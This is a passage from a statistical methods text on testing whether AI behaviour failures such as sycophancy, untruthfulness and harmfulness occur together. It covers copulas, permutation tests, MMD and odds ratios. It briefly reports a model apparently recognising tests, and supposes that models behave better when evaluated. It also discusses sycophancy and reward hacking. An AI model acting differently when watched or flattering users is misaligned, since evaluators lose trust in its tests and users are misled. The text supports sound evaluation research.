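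All these experiments compare models, whereas the joint failure rate concerns transcripts from a single model. Suppose fine-tuning raises the failure rate of each of two attributes from 0% to 20%, and the failures are independent within the fine-tuned model. An evaluator who thinks she is equally likely to have the original or the fine-tuned model should expect each attribute to fail in 10% of transcripts. She should expect both to fail in 2%, twice what independence would give, even though the two failures are independent within each model.

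Here, the shared variable V in the one-factor model from earlier sections takes a new value with each training run rather than each conversation. Thousands of transcripts from one model therefore share a single draw of V, just as millions of mortgages went through the same fall in house prices. A developer needs many training runs to learn how often training goes wrong on several attributes at once.

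Emergent misalignment also raises the separate failure rates, so a developer who tested the affected attributes one at a time would notice it. It therefore does not by itself show that separate scores are inadequate. Joint scores matter more if dependence can change while the separate rates stay roughly the same, which these experiments were not designed to test.

### Agreement and praise as separate behaviours

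Behaviours with the same name can have different mechanisms. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated two kinds of sycophancy: agreeing with a false claim when the model knows the right answer, and praising the user. They also studied genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true.

For each behaviour, they averaged a model's internal activity in examples that showed the behaviour and subtracted the average for examples that did not. They could add the resulting direction to the model's activity to make the behaviour more common. If one mechanism produced all three behaviours, adding one direction should have changed them all. The table gives the average effects, in percentage points.

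| Model | Behaviour targeted | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The two kinds of sycophancy are therefore largely separable, though less so for praise in Llama. In longer conversations, making Qwen3-30B more agreeable caused it to give in to the user earlier but did not change how often it praised them.

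This is strong evidence against a single sycophancy mechanism, but weaker evidence about how often the two behaviours occur together. The researchers built their main dataset so that praise varied independently of whether the user's claim was correct, which removes any natural link between the two. In ordinary use, a person who badly wants approval might prompt both behaviours even if they have separate mechanisms, in which case the common cause would be in the conversation. Even so, a developer who trains a model to disagree with false claims should not expect this to reduce flattery.

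### Sycophancy and truthfulness in Gemini models

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured how often such failures occur together. It gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, with no safety instructions, a simple instruction to correct false premises, or a longer reasoning procedure. A judge model scored the 8,830 responses from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on several attributes, including sycophancy and truthfulness. The Spearman correlation (the Pearson correlation between ranks) between sycophancy and truthfulness scores was 0.40 across all responses, 0.30 in Gemini 2.0, 0.41 in Gemini 2.5 and 0.50 in Gemini 3.0.

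Average sycophancy was nearly the same in Gemini 2.0 (1.43) and Gemini 3.0 (1.48). Unlike emergent misalignment, this looks like a case in which dependence increases while a failure rate barely changes. Keough concludes that sycophancy now comes with a larger loss of truthfulness.

But 94% of the responses had the best possible truthfulness score, so the correlation depends almost entirely on the other 6%. With so many tied scores, and given the published distribution of sycophancy scores, the correlation can't exceed about 0.45. It would reach that maximum if the truthfulness penalties fell exactly on the most sycophantic 6% of responses. The observed 0.40 is therefore close to the maximum, although 0.40 usually suggests a moderate link.

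This limit also changes with the number of truthfulness penalties. Suppose the responses with a penalty are a random sample of those that score at least 3 for sycophancy. If the distribution of sycophancy scores stays the same, this rule gives the following correlations.

| Responses with a truthfulness penalty | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.29 |
| 6% | 0.41 |
| 9% | 0.51 |

These figures almost exactly match those for the three Gemini generations. The reported increase could therefore come from truthfulness penalties becoming more common, with no change in how they relate to sycophancy. That would still be a deterioration, but in the marginal distribution of truthfulness, so it would show up in an ordinary truthfulness score.

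The 8,830 responses are also not independent, because the same 350 prompts recur across models and conditions. Keough estimates that they carry as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, so the published confidence intervals should be roughly 2.3 times as wide.

### One judge for every attribute

Keough's judge scored all the attributes in a single call, which can itself make the scores correlate. An off-putting tone, for example, may lead the judge to mark a response down on every attribute, which psychologists call a halo effect.

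A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that about a third of the variation in the scores for each of two attributes is noise, meaning that it does not come from differences between responses. Keough found about this much noise in individual judges' votes.

| True correlation | Noise in the two scores | Correlation an evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identical | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | Independent | 0.33 |

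In the first row, unrelated attributes appear related because the judge makes the same error on both. In the second, the errors are unrelated and make a real link look weaker than it is. An evaluator who has only the observed correlation can't tell these situations apart.

In Keough's data, the correlation between attributes depends on who scores them. Five human raters and the main judge scored the same 73 responses for sycophancy and for failure to refuse. The correlation between the two attributes was 0.71 in the human scores and 0.07 in the judge's. The raters were the author and people close to him, so their scores are not a reliable standard, but a gap this large is still a reason for caution. On a sample of 1,200 responses, three other judge models gave correlations of 0.23, 0.26 and 0.41.

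Attribute definitions can also overlap. Keough's rubric gives the worst truthfulness score to a response that invents facts or agrees with the user's errors, and the worst sycophancy score to one that enthusiastically validates a false or harmful premise. A response that enthusiastically validates a user's false claim therefore gets the worst score on both. That part of the correlation comes from the rubric's wording, so it would appear even if the judges were perfectly accurate.

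Response length may also influence the scores. Longer responses tended to get worse sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.18 overall and 0.55 on prompts where the user claimed authority. Long responses may contain more flattery, or judges may penalise length. If longer responses also contain more factual errors, sycophancy and truthfulness scores will be linked through length whichever explanation is right. Rao and colleagues encountered a similar problem in fine-tuning. Misaligned models appeared to return rapidly to good behaviour, but this effect largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length.

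### Easy and hard prompts

Model B's totals, including its 50 joint failures, could come from an evaluation in which one prompt in five is hard, so they do not prove that dishonesty and harm are linked in the model.

| Prompts | Transcripts | Honesty failures | Harm-avoidance failures | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Easy | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
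| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 10 |

The two failures are independent within each group. The dependence in the bottom row comes entirely from pooling the two groups, because a transcript with one failure must come from a hard prompt, and hard prompts make the other failure likely too.

This dependence is false for some questions but not for others. If users send the same mixture of prompts, they will encounter 50 joint failures per 1,000 conversations, so a developer forecasting harm should use that number. But the developer should not conclude that making the model more honest would also make it less harmful, or that model B has a defect that model A lacks, since model A may just have had easier prompts.

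When easy and hard prompts are pooled, the measured dependence also changes with the mix of prompts in deployment. If only 5% of users' prompts are hard, each attribute fails in 2.5% of conversations and both fail in 1.25%. Joint failures fall from 50 to about 12 per 1,000, but rise from five to 20 times the rate expected under independence, although the model is the same. Something similar could happen if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Anthropic found signs inside Mythos 5.1 that it recognised tests, including in cases where it did not say so. If a model is less careful in real use, several attributes could get worse together, and tests that it recognises would not show this.

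Pooling different models causes the same problem as pooling different prompts. Domingues and colleagues report each model's average change in sycophancy and in deception after harmful fine-tuning. The correlation between these two changes is 0.45 across the eight models. It falls to −0.52 without the most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, and the least affected, Qwen3.8-27B. Six models are far too few to establish a negative link, but the positive correlation arises mainly because one model changed a lot on everything and another hardly changed at all. Domingues and colleagues subtract each dataset's average before calculating their own correlations, which removes differences between datasets but not differences in how susceptible the models are.

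### Collecting data for a joint analysis

These problems suggest several rules for an evaluator who wants to measure joint failures:

1. **Score every attribute on the same transcripts.** Domingues and colleagues use about 400 test items for each behaviour, but the items differ between behaviours. This is a good way to compare profiles, but it cannot give a joint failure rate for any pair.
2. **Use a separate call, and preferably a different judge model, for each attribute.** Each judge should see only its own rubric, and the rubrics should not count the same fault twice. Different judges can still share errors, so this reduces the problem without removing it.
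3. **Run each prompt several times and compare failures within groups of similar prompts.** For each group, multiply the number of transcripts by the two failure rates to get the joint failures expected under independence, then add these up. For the hard and easy prompts above, the total is 50, exactly the number observed.
4. **Record when an attribute could not fail.** A model can't refuse a harmful request that nobody made. For prompts seeking validation of a lifestyle choice, 52% of the votes by Keough's judges came with a note that the user had asked for nothing harmful. Counting such cases as passes mixes transcripts that tested the attribute with others that did not.
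5. **Keep the prompt, response length, judge and individual votes for every score.** Keough could not confirm that one judge configuration had scored all the responses, because the original run did not log it.

An evaluator can also measure the halo effect directly by having two judges score the same responses for honesty and harm. She compares the correlation between one judge's honesty and harm scores with the correlation between that judge's honesty scores and the other judge's harm scores. Noise weakens both correlations, but only the first includes an individual judge's tendency to mark a response up or down on everything. A large gap is a sign of a halo effect. She could run this test on Keough's released votes, in which four judges scored the same 1,200 responses on three attributes.

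Excluding transcripts can also distort the result. Domingues and colleagues leave out incoherent responses and, for four of the eight behaviours, refusals. This is reasonable when measuring one behaviour at a time. But a refusal usually avoids both a harmful answer and a false one, so leaving refusals out can remove a shared reason for passing both tests. A joint analysis should report results with and without refusals.

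### Where the credit analogy breaks

In credit, tranche prices gave a frequent outside estimate of dependence, and traders could at least tell from the conflicting implied correlations that the model was wrong. AI behaviour has no comparable market, so if a developer reports that two failures are nearly independent, outsiders can check only by running their own tests or obtaining the transcripts.

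Credit also has an agreed measure of loss. A tranche's contract specifies how many dollars its holder loses for any set of defaults, so the joint distribution of defaults and recoveries determines the risk. There is no agreed value of D for a conversation that is both dishonest and harmful, so two evaluators with the same table could rank models A and B differently without either making a mistake.

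Developers still have to choose a value for D, at least implicitly, when they train a model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how training compresses criteria such as truthfulness, tone and safety into a single reward. If that reward is a weighted sum of pass-or-fail scores, D equals a + b, so a model loses the same amount of reward whether it fails on both attributes in one conversation or on each in a separate conversation.

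A default is also easier to define than dishonesty. Whether a borrower has missed a payment does not depend on which analyst looks at the loan, but two judges may disagree about whether a response is sycophantic, and the rubric for one behaviour may overlap with the rubric for another. A correlation between loans can be hard to estimate, but a correlation between behaviours may also come partly from how they are scored.

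Evaluators have a large advantage over credit analysts because they can run experiments. Nobody could repeat the 2000s with a different housing market, but a developer can give a model the same prompt 1,000 times, count the joint failures, then change one sentence and repeat the test. This makes common causes in prompts and instructions much easier to find. Common causes in training are more expensive to study because each observation requires another trained model.

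## Tests for a difference in dependence

A developer who changes one sentence in a prompt and counts joint failures before and after has to decide whether the two counts differ by more than chance. Models A and B from the previous section show how the usual comparison can fail. In 1,000 transcripts each, both had 100 honesty failures and 100 harm-avoidance failures, so a test of either rate finds no difference. But model A failed on both attributes in 10 transcripts and model B in 50. The gap is 4 percentage points, and its standard error is

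√(0.01 × 0.99/1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/1,000) = 0.76 points,

so the joint failure rates are 5.3 standard errors apart. If the transcripts are independent of each other, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

This was easy because there were only two attributes and the evaluator knew which combination to count. With more attributes, or with scores on a scale, she has a choice of tests, and they don't all test the same hypothesis.

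### Three null hypotheses

A test starts from a null hypothesis and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis were true. Three null hypotheses matter for dependence. In the table, F and G are the marginal distribution functions of two attributes, H is their joint distribution function and C is their copula.

| Null hypothesis | In symbols | Question for the evaluator |
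|---|---|---|
| Independence | H(x, y) = F(x) · G(y) | Within one model, do two failures coincide more or less often than chance? |
| Same joint distribution | H_A = H_B | Do two models, or a simulation and real people, differ in any way that the scores record? |
| Same copula | C_A = C_B | Do the attributes go together differently in two models, leaving aside any difference in the separate scores? |

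Suppose a third model fails on each attribute in 5% of transcripts, independently. Its joint distribution differs from model A's because its failures are rarer, but the attributes are independent in both models. If all the marginals match, two models have the same joint distribution exactly when they have the same copula, so any difference between their joint distributions is a dependence failure.

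Testing each model separately for independence does not show whether the models differ in dependence. With the failure rates above, independence predicts 10 joint failures. A test at the 5% level would reject independence for a model with 17 joint failures but not for one with 13, even though the difference between 17 and 13 is only 0.7 standard errors.

### Shuffling one column

The simplest test of independence works as follows:

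1. Count the joint failures in the table of transcripts.
2. Shuffle the harm column at random and leave the honesty column alone. Both failure rates stay the same, but any link between the columns disappears.
3. Count the joint failures again, and repeat the shuffle 9,999 times.
4. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles with at least as many joint failures as the real table, divided by 10,000.

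For both models, shuffling gives 10 joint failures on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Model A's actual count equals this average, and model B's is 14 standard deviations above it.

If the scores have many possible values, the evaluator needs a statistic that responds to any kind of dependence. Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, describe one called distance covariance. For every two transcripts i and j, take the gap between their honesty scores and the gap between their harm scores. Arrange each set of gaps in a square table, subtract the row and column averages, and add back the overall average. If the results are A_ij and B_ij, the squared distance covariance is

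(1/n²) Σ A_ij · B_ij.

With unlimited data, the squared distance covariance is zero only if the attributes are independent. Given enough data, it would therefore detect the dependence in a t copula with ρ = 0, whose Kendall correlation is zero. On pass-or-fail data it equals four times the square of the excess joint failure rate, so it adds nothing to counting joint failures directly.

### Two-way tables and odds ratios

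To compare two models on pass-or-fail data, an evaluator can list all four combinations.

| | Both fail | Only honesty fails | Only harm avoidance fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 850 |
| Expected in each, if the models are the same | 30 | 70 | 70 | 830 |

Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the eight cells. Here it is 50.5, with a p-value below one in a billion. More than half of the total comes from the joint failures, because dividing by the expected count gives rare combinations more weight. But the statistic tests the joint distribution, so it would also reject if only the honesty rates differed.

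The odds ratio isolates the dependence. It is 10 × 810/(90 × 90) = 1 for model A and 50 × 850/(50 × 50) = 17 for model B. The logarithms of these ratios differ by ln 17 = 2.83. The standard error of that difference is the square root of the sum of 1/count over all eight cells, which is 0.43. The difference is therefore 6.6 standard errors, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the odds ratios runs from 7.3 to 39. This standard error is unreliable when any count is close to zero.

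When the failure rates differ, equal odds ratios do not imply equal copulas. With a Gaussian copula and a latent correlation of 0.5, the odds ratio is 7.8 if each attribute fails in 5% of transcripts. If a stricter definition of failure or a better model lowers both rates to 0.5%, the same copula gives an odds ratio of about 24. An evaluator who compares odds ratios will report that the dependence has increased, while one who compares latent correlations will report no change. Which of them is right cannot be determined from pass-or-fail data, so the report should state which measure it uses.

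### Comparing correlation matrices

Ten attributes have 45 pairwise correlations, and evaluators often compare two such sets with a single number. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė correlate the entries of the simulated correlation matrix with those of the human one. This measures whether the pattern is right but not its strength, because a simulation with every correlation at half its human value would still score 1. They also report the average absolute difference between the entries, which would reveal this error.

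Neither number gives a p-value on its own. To get one, an evaluator can standardise each column within each model, sum the squared differences between the two models' correlations, and compare the total with totals obtained by randomly shuffling the transcripts' model labels. This test is only approximately valid if the marginals differ, because standardising equalises the means and variances but not the rest of each distribution.

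Fisher's textbook formula for a single correlation assumes normal data. The indicator correlations of models A and B are 0 and 0.44, which are 10.7 standard errors apart by Fisher's formula and 7.9 by a formula suited to pass-or-fail data. The conclusion is the same here, but with smaller differences Fisher's formula would produce false alarms.

Comparing correlations misses differences in the shape of the dependence. The Gaussian and t copulas in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) share a correlation parameter and therefore a Kendall correlation, so comparing Kendall correlations cannot distinguish them, however much data there is. Comparing pairwise correlations also misses differences that appear only in how often three or more attributes fail together.

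### Maximum mean discrepancy

More general tests compare whole joint distributions. The best known uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed. It relies on a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two transcripts' scores are. If x and x′ are random transcripts from one model and y and y′ from the other,

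MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

If two models are the same, two transcripts from different models are on average as similar as two from the same model, and the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is zero. To test this, an evaluator estimates MMD² from the data, then pools the transcripts, randomly reassigns the model labels many times, and checks how often the relabelled data give a value at least as large as the original estimate.

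The kernel determines which differences the test can find. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two vectors of scores. With this kernel, MMD² is zero only if the joint distributions are identical. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, the test compares only means, variances and correlations, so it misses other differences in the shape of the joint distributions.

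In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) used a Gaussian kernel to compare human texts with texts by seven open models. They counted 67 grammatical features in each text, such as nominalisations and past-tense verbs, and compared 600 texts per sample in five kinds of writing. As a baseline, they compared random samples of human texts with each other, much like the split-half ceiling for surveys. In all five kinds of writing, every model was further from the human texts than the human samples were from each other. But the models also used many single features more or less often than people do, and the test responds to differences in marginals as well as in dependence, so the result is not evidence that the models combine features differently from people.

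Nieth and colleagues follow the usual rule of setting σ to the median distance between texts. This rule fails when most transcripts pass everything. In the combined data from models A and B, 70% of transcript pairs have identical results, so the median distance is zero and the Gaussian kernel is undefined. A kernel that equals 1 for identical results and 0 otherwise avoids the problem. *AgentProv* (2026) uses such a kernel to check which model a provider is running, by comparing the tools that AI agents choose in response to standard prompts.

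With this kernel, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' shares of each combination. For models A and B, it is 4 × 0.04² = 0.0064, with a p-value of about 0.0001. This p-value is far larger than the one from the chi-squared test because, as Gretton and colleagues note, chi-squared divides each squared difference by the probability of the combination and MMD does not.

For rarer failures, the choice of test can change the conclusion. Suppose two models each produce 10,000 transcripts and fail on each of two attributes 100 times, but one model has 1 joint failure and the other has 20. The chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, while MMD gives about 0.14.

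Some kernels cannot detect dependence at all. One example is the preferred kernel in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which tests whether companies that sell access to Llama models run them unaltered. The kernel compares two responses to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). With an average of ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against various alterations. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services.

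But this kernel is a sum over positions, so its MMD² is a sum of squared differences in token frequencies at each position and does not compare combinations of tokens across positions. An evaluator who used the same kernel on honesty and harm avoidance would get exactly zero for models A and B. The test works for Gao and colleagues because alterations such as storing a model's weights at lower precision also change the frequencies of single tokens.

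Practical problems can also invalidate such tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied Gao and colleagues' method to smaller models run at lower precision and found that the method's power stayed below 20%. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be large when they ran on different software, so an evaluator comparing two versions of a model should run both on the same software.

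### Energy distance

The energy distance replaces the kernel with ordinary distance. Rizzo and Székely define its square as

D² = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between two transcripts' scores. It is zero only if the joint distributions are the same, and random relabelling again gives the p-value. The evaluator does not have to choose σ, but she should put the attributes on a common scale, because those with a wider range of scores otherwise dominate the distances.

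The choice of distance also matters. With city-block distance, which adds the gaps on each attribute, D² splits into one term for each marginal, so it is exactly zero for models A and B. With squared distance, D² detects only differences in the means.

### Training a classifier

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn the comparison into a prediction problem:

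1. Label every transcript from one model 0 and every transcript from the other 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Mix them and split them at random into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label from the scores.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare the accuracy with what guessing would give. If the models are the same, the number of correct predictions among n test transcripts follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2.

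If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power at significance level α is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ).

The best possible rule for telling models A and B apart is to guess A when exactly one attribute fails and B otherwise, which is right 54% of the time. Even if the classifier learns this rule perfectly, the test has 81% power at the 5% level with half of the 2,000 transcripts in the test set. In the example with 1 and 20 joint failures, the power is only about 10%. The test wastes information by setting aside half of the data for training and by counting every transcript equally, although most transcripts pass on both attributes and give little information about which model produced them.

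The classifier also has to be able to use combinations of attributes. Ordinary logistic regression gives each attribute its own weight, so it would learn nothing here because the marginals match. The evaluator needs to add a term for joint failure or use a more flexible method, such as a small neural network. The test has low power, but it is useful in practice because the evaluator can read the transcripts that the classifier identifies most confidently and see how the models differ.

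### The copula equality test

All these general tests react to differences in the marginals. Rémillard and Scaillet (2009), in *Testing for equality between two copulas*, removed the marginals first. They apply the rank transform described earlier to each sample separately. The empirical copula C_A(u, v) is the share of model A's transcripts whose ranks are at most u on one attribute and at most v on the other. The test statistic is

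S = (1/n_A + 1/n_B)⁻¹ ∫∫ (C_A(u, v) − C_B(u, v))² du dv,

which extends to any number of attributes and has an exact formula, so no numerical integration is necessary.

Getting the p-value is harder. Simple relabelling is not valid if the marginals differ, and Rémillard and Scaillet note that the ordinary bootstrap, which redraws transcripts from the data, also fails for this statistic. They use a multiplier bootstrap instead:

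1. Give each transcript a random multiplier drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and subtract the average multiplier in its sample.
2. At each point (u, v), add up the multipliers of the transcripts whose ranks are at most u and v, and divide by √n. The result imitates the random error in the empirical copula.
3. Subtract a correction for having estimated the ranks from the same data. This uses the slope of the empirical copula in each direction.
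4. Do the same for the other sample, take the difference between the two simulated errors, weighted for sample size, and integrate its square as in S.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated values that exceed S.

The multipliers average zero, so the simulated differences contain sampling error but no real difference between the copulas. When transcripts from the two models are paired, for example because both models answered the same prompt, the two transcripts in each pair get the same multiplier. Rémillard and Plante wrote software for the test in R, with an option for paired data.

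Rémillard and Scaillet simulated pairs of Clayton copulas, one with a Kendall correlation of 0.2 and the other with a value from 0.2 to 0.8. The table shows how often the test rejected at the 5% level.

| Kendall correlation in the second sample | 50 observations per sample | 100 observations per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no difference) | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.3 | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 88.5% |
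| 0.7 | 97.6% | 100% |

Small samples are enough to detect a large change in the strength of dependence but not a modest one. In all the simulations, the two copulas came from the same family, so the results do not show how well the test detects a difference in the shape of dependence.

On real data, the test detected a difference between Chinese and American students (samples of 559 and 443) in the dependence between positive mood and life satisfaction. Another application compared the dependence between hospital charges and other charges in two groups of insured women. The p-value was 0.065, and the paper concluded that the two groups should pay the same premiums if their marginals are similar. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to find a difference does not establish that there is none. An evaluator who wants to show that a new model is no worse should report an interval for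 the difference in joint failures.

Several papers propose newer versions. *Randomization Tests for Equality in Dependence Structure* (2018) replaces the multipliers with a randomisation procedure. *Testing the equality of the copulas of two multivariate populations* (2023) smooths the empirical copulas. *Pattern-based tests for two-dimensional copulas* (2026) compares patterns in how the ranks are ordered.

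### Tied scores

Rémillard and Scaillet assume continuous scores. If 90% of transcripts get the top score on a scale from 1 to 10, most ranks are tied and the p-values are unreliable.

One way to handle ties is to break them at random, separately for each attribute, and repeat the test many times to see how much the result varies. But random tie-breaking makes the ranks independent within each group of ties. If 90% of one model's transcripts get the best score and 95% of the other's do, the tied groups differ in size, and the test can reject equality of the copulas even when the unseen continuous scores have the same copula.

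If the marginals match, the evaluator doesn't need to rank the scores. She can test whether the joint distributions are the same by relabelling transcripts, and this test remains valid however many scores are tied. If the marginals differ, she can convert the scores to pass or fail at a stated threshold and compare odds ratios, subject to the caveat about changing failure rates.

### Differences that appear only in the tail

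A difference between two copulas can matter for safety and still barely affect a general test. S adds up squared differences over the whole square of possible ranks, and the corner where both ranks are in their worst 5% makes up only 0.25% of that square. More generally, Gretton and colleagues show that for any fixed sample size, there are some differences that no test can detect.

An evaluator who knows which part of the joint distribution to test can instead count joint failures at chosen thresholds. Suppose one model has a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5 and the other a t copula with ν = 4 and the same ρ. The table shows roughly how many transcripts she needs from each model to detect the difference with 80% power.

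| Each attribute's worst | Joint failures per million, Gaussian | Joint failures per million, t | Transcripts needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12,200 | 17,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 1,400 | 19,000 |
| 0.05% | 21 | 130 | 100,000 |

The 5% threshold needs the fewest transcripts, but, as explained earlier, it takes at least two thresholds to tell a difference in the strength of dependence from a difference in its shape.

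*Multiplier bootstrap of tail copulas with applications* (2011) gives a formal test of whether two copulas have the same tail. The test assumes both have some tail dependence, which excludes the Gaussian copula, so it could not be used for the comparison in the table.

### Several responses to one prompt

So far, we have treated every transcript as independent. But evaluators often collect several responses to each prompt, and responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 1,000 transcripts from each model are ten responses to each of 100 prompts. In the worst case, all ten responses to a prompt have the same outcome, so model B's 50 joint failures come from five prompts and model A's 10 come from one. The comparison is then 5 out of 100 against 1 out of 100, and the gap shrinks from 5.3 standard errors to 1.7.

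The remedy is to resample prompts instead of transcripts:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear more than once.
2. For each prompt drawn, include all the responses by both models.
3. Recalculate the difference in joint failure rates, or any other statistic.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval.

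To get a p-value, one can randomly swap the two models' labels, with probability 1/2 for each prompt, keeping all the responses to a prompt together. In the worst case above, if model A's bad prompt is also one of model B's five, the models differ on four prompts, all in the same direction. Random swaps would put all four differences in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so the difference between 50 joint failures and 10 would not be significant.

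The classifier test needs the same care. All responses to a prompt should go into the same set, either training or test, and the evaluator should replace the binomial distribution with one obtained by relabelling whole prompts.

In a test of independence, the way of shuffling also determines the question. Rizzo and Székely point out that shuffling is valid only if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information under the null hypothesis. Shuffling the harm column across all transcripts breaks this condition if responses to a prompt resemble each other. There are two alternatives:

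- Shuffling harm scores among the responses to the same prompt tests whether the failures are linked beyond the effect of the prompt.
- Moving each prompt's whole block of harm scores to another prompt tests whether prompts that cause one failure also tend to cause the other. This requires the same number of responses for every prompt.

Testing for dependence within prompts and across prompts can give opposite results. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) queried eight language-model classifiers 100 times each on 20 prompts. It shuffled each classifier's answers separately within each prompt and measured dependence by total correlation, the sum of the classifiers' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. The test rejected independence on only 1 of the 20 prompts, about what chance would produce, but correlations across prompts reached 0.69. Independence within prompts is expected in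 this experiment because separate calls to different classifiers share only the prompt. Two attributes of the same transcript share much more, so an evaluator should not assume that they are independent within a prompt.

When there is only one response per prompt, an evaluator can adjust for the difficulty of each prompt, as Kuai and colleagues did for pairs of models. Their adjusted index was related to judges' bias, but the plain correlation between two models' errors was almost unrelated to that bias (0.06).

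### Correcting for 45 pairs

An evaluator who tests all 45 pairs among ten attributes at the 5% level should expect 2.25 false alarms even if nothing has changed. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.05/45 = 0.0011, which corresponds to 3.3 standard errors instead of 2. The test then needs about 2.1 times as many transcripts to keep the same power. With 999 relabellings the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, barely below the limit, so the evaluator should use 10,000 or more.

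Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used it for the 666 pairs among their 37 models.

Neither method takes into account that the 45 tests overlap, since each attribute appears in nine pairs. A permutation test can do so:

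1. Relabel the prompts at random and calculate the difference for all 45 pairs, each in standard errors.
2. Keep only the largest of the 45, ignoring signs.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report a pair as changed if its real difference exceeds 95% of these maximums.

This is probably the best choice for claiming that a particular pair has changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and suits choosing which pairs to investigate. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × (its position)/45, and reports that pair and all those before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported pairs to about 5%, instead of trying to avoid any false alarm. Kuai and colleagues applied it to the 153 pairs formed by their 18 models.

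Corrections for multiple testing work only if the evaluator counts every test she ran. If she tries three thresholds for failure on each of 45 pairs, she has run 135 tests. Testing only a few dangerous pairs, chosen before she sees the data, reduces the number of tests and gives each one more power.

### Choosing a test

Each test below needs its prompt-level version when there are several responses per prompt.

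| Question | Data | Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two failures coincide more often than chance in one model? | Pass or fail | Shuffle one column and count joint failures | Hard prompts alone can cause a rejection, unless the shuffle stays within prompts |
| Are two attributes related in any way in one model? | Scores with many values | Distance covariance with shuffling | Low power if only rare extremes are linked |
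| Has the joint failure rate changed between models? | Pass or fail | Difference in joint failure rates | Also changes when the separate rates do |
| Has the dependence changed, although the failure rates have too? | Pass or fail | Ratio of odds ratios | Equal odds ratios do not mean equal copulas |
| Which of many pairs have changed? | Pass or fail, or scores | Differences in correlations or log odds ratios, corrected for the number of pairs | Misses shape and failures of three or more attributes |
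| Do two samples differ in any way? | Pass or fail, few attributes | Chi-squared test on all combinations | Does not separate marginals from dependence |
| Do two samples differ in any way? | Scores on many attributes | MMD with a Gaussian kernel, or energy distance | The same, with low power for rare failures |
| Which transcripts distinguish two models? | Many attributes of mixed types | Classifier test | Low power |
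| Is the copula the same, although the marginals differ? | Continuous scores with few ties | Rémillard and Scaillet's test | Unreliable with many ties, weak in the tail |
| Do the extremes coincide equally often? | Scores for tens of thousands of transcripts | Joint failures at two or more thresholds set in advance | Needs very large samples at strict thresholds |

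## Estimating rare joint failures

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the evaluator has seen. To estimate a rate to within about 20% of its value, she needs roughly 100 failures. If each of two attributes fails in 5% of transcripts, 2,000 transcripts contain 100 failures on each. If the attributes are independent, the same transcripts contain five joint failures, and collecting 100 would take 40,000 transcripts. If both separate rates fall to 0.5%, she needs 20,000 transcripts to estimate each separate rate and 4 million to estimate the joint rate.

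### Exact intervals and the rule of three

The usual interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate is unreliable when there are few failures. With no failures, it runs from zero to zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would occur 2.5% of the time.

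| Joint failures in 3,000 transcripts | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0008% to 0.19% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.05% to 0.39% |
| 15 | 0.50% | 0.28% to 0.82% |

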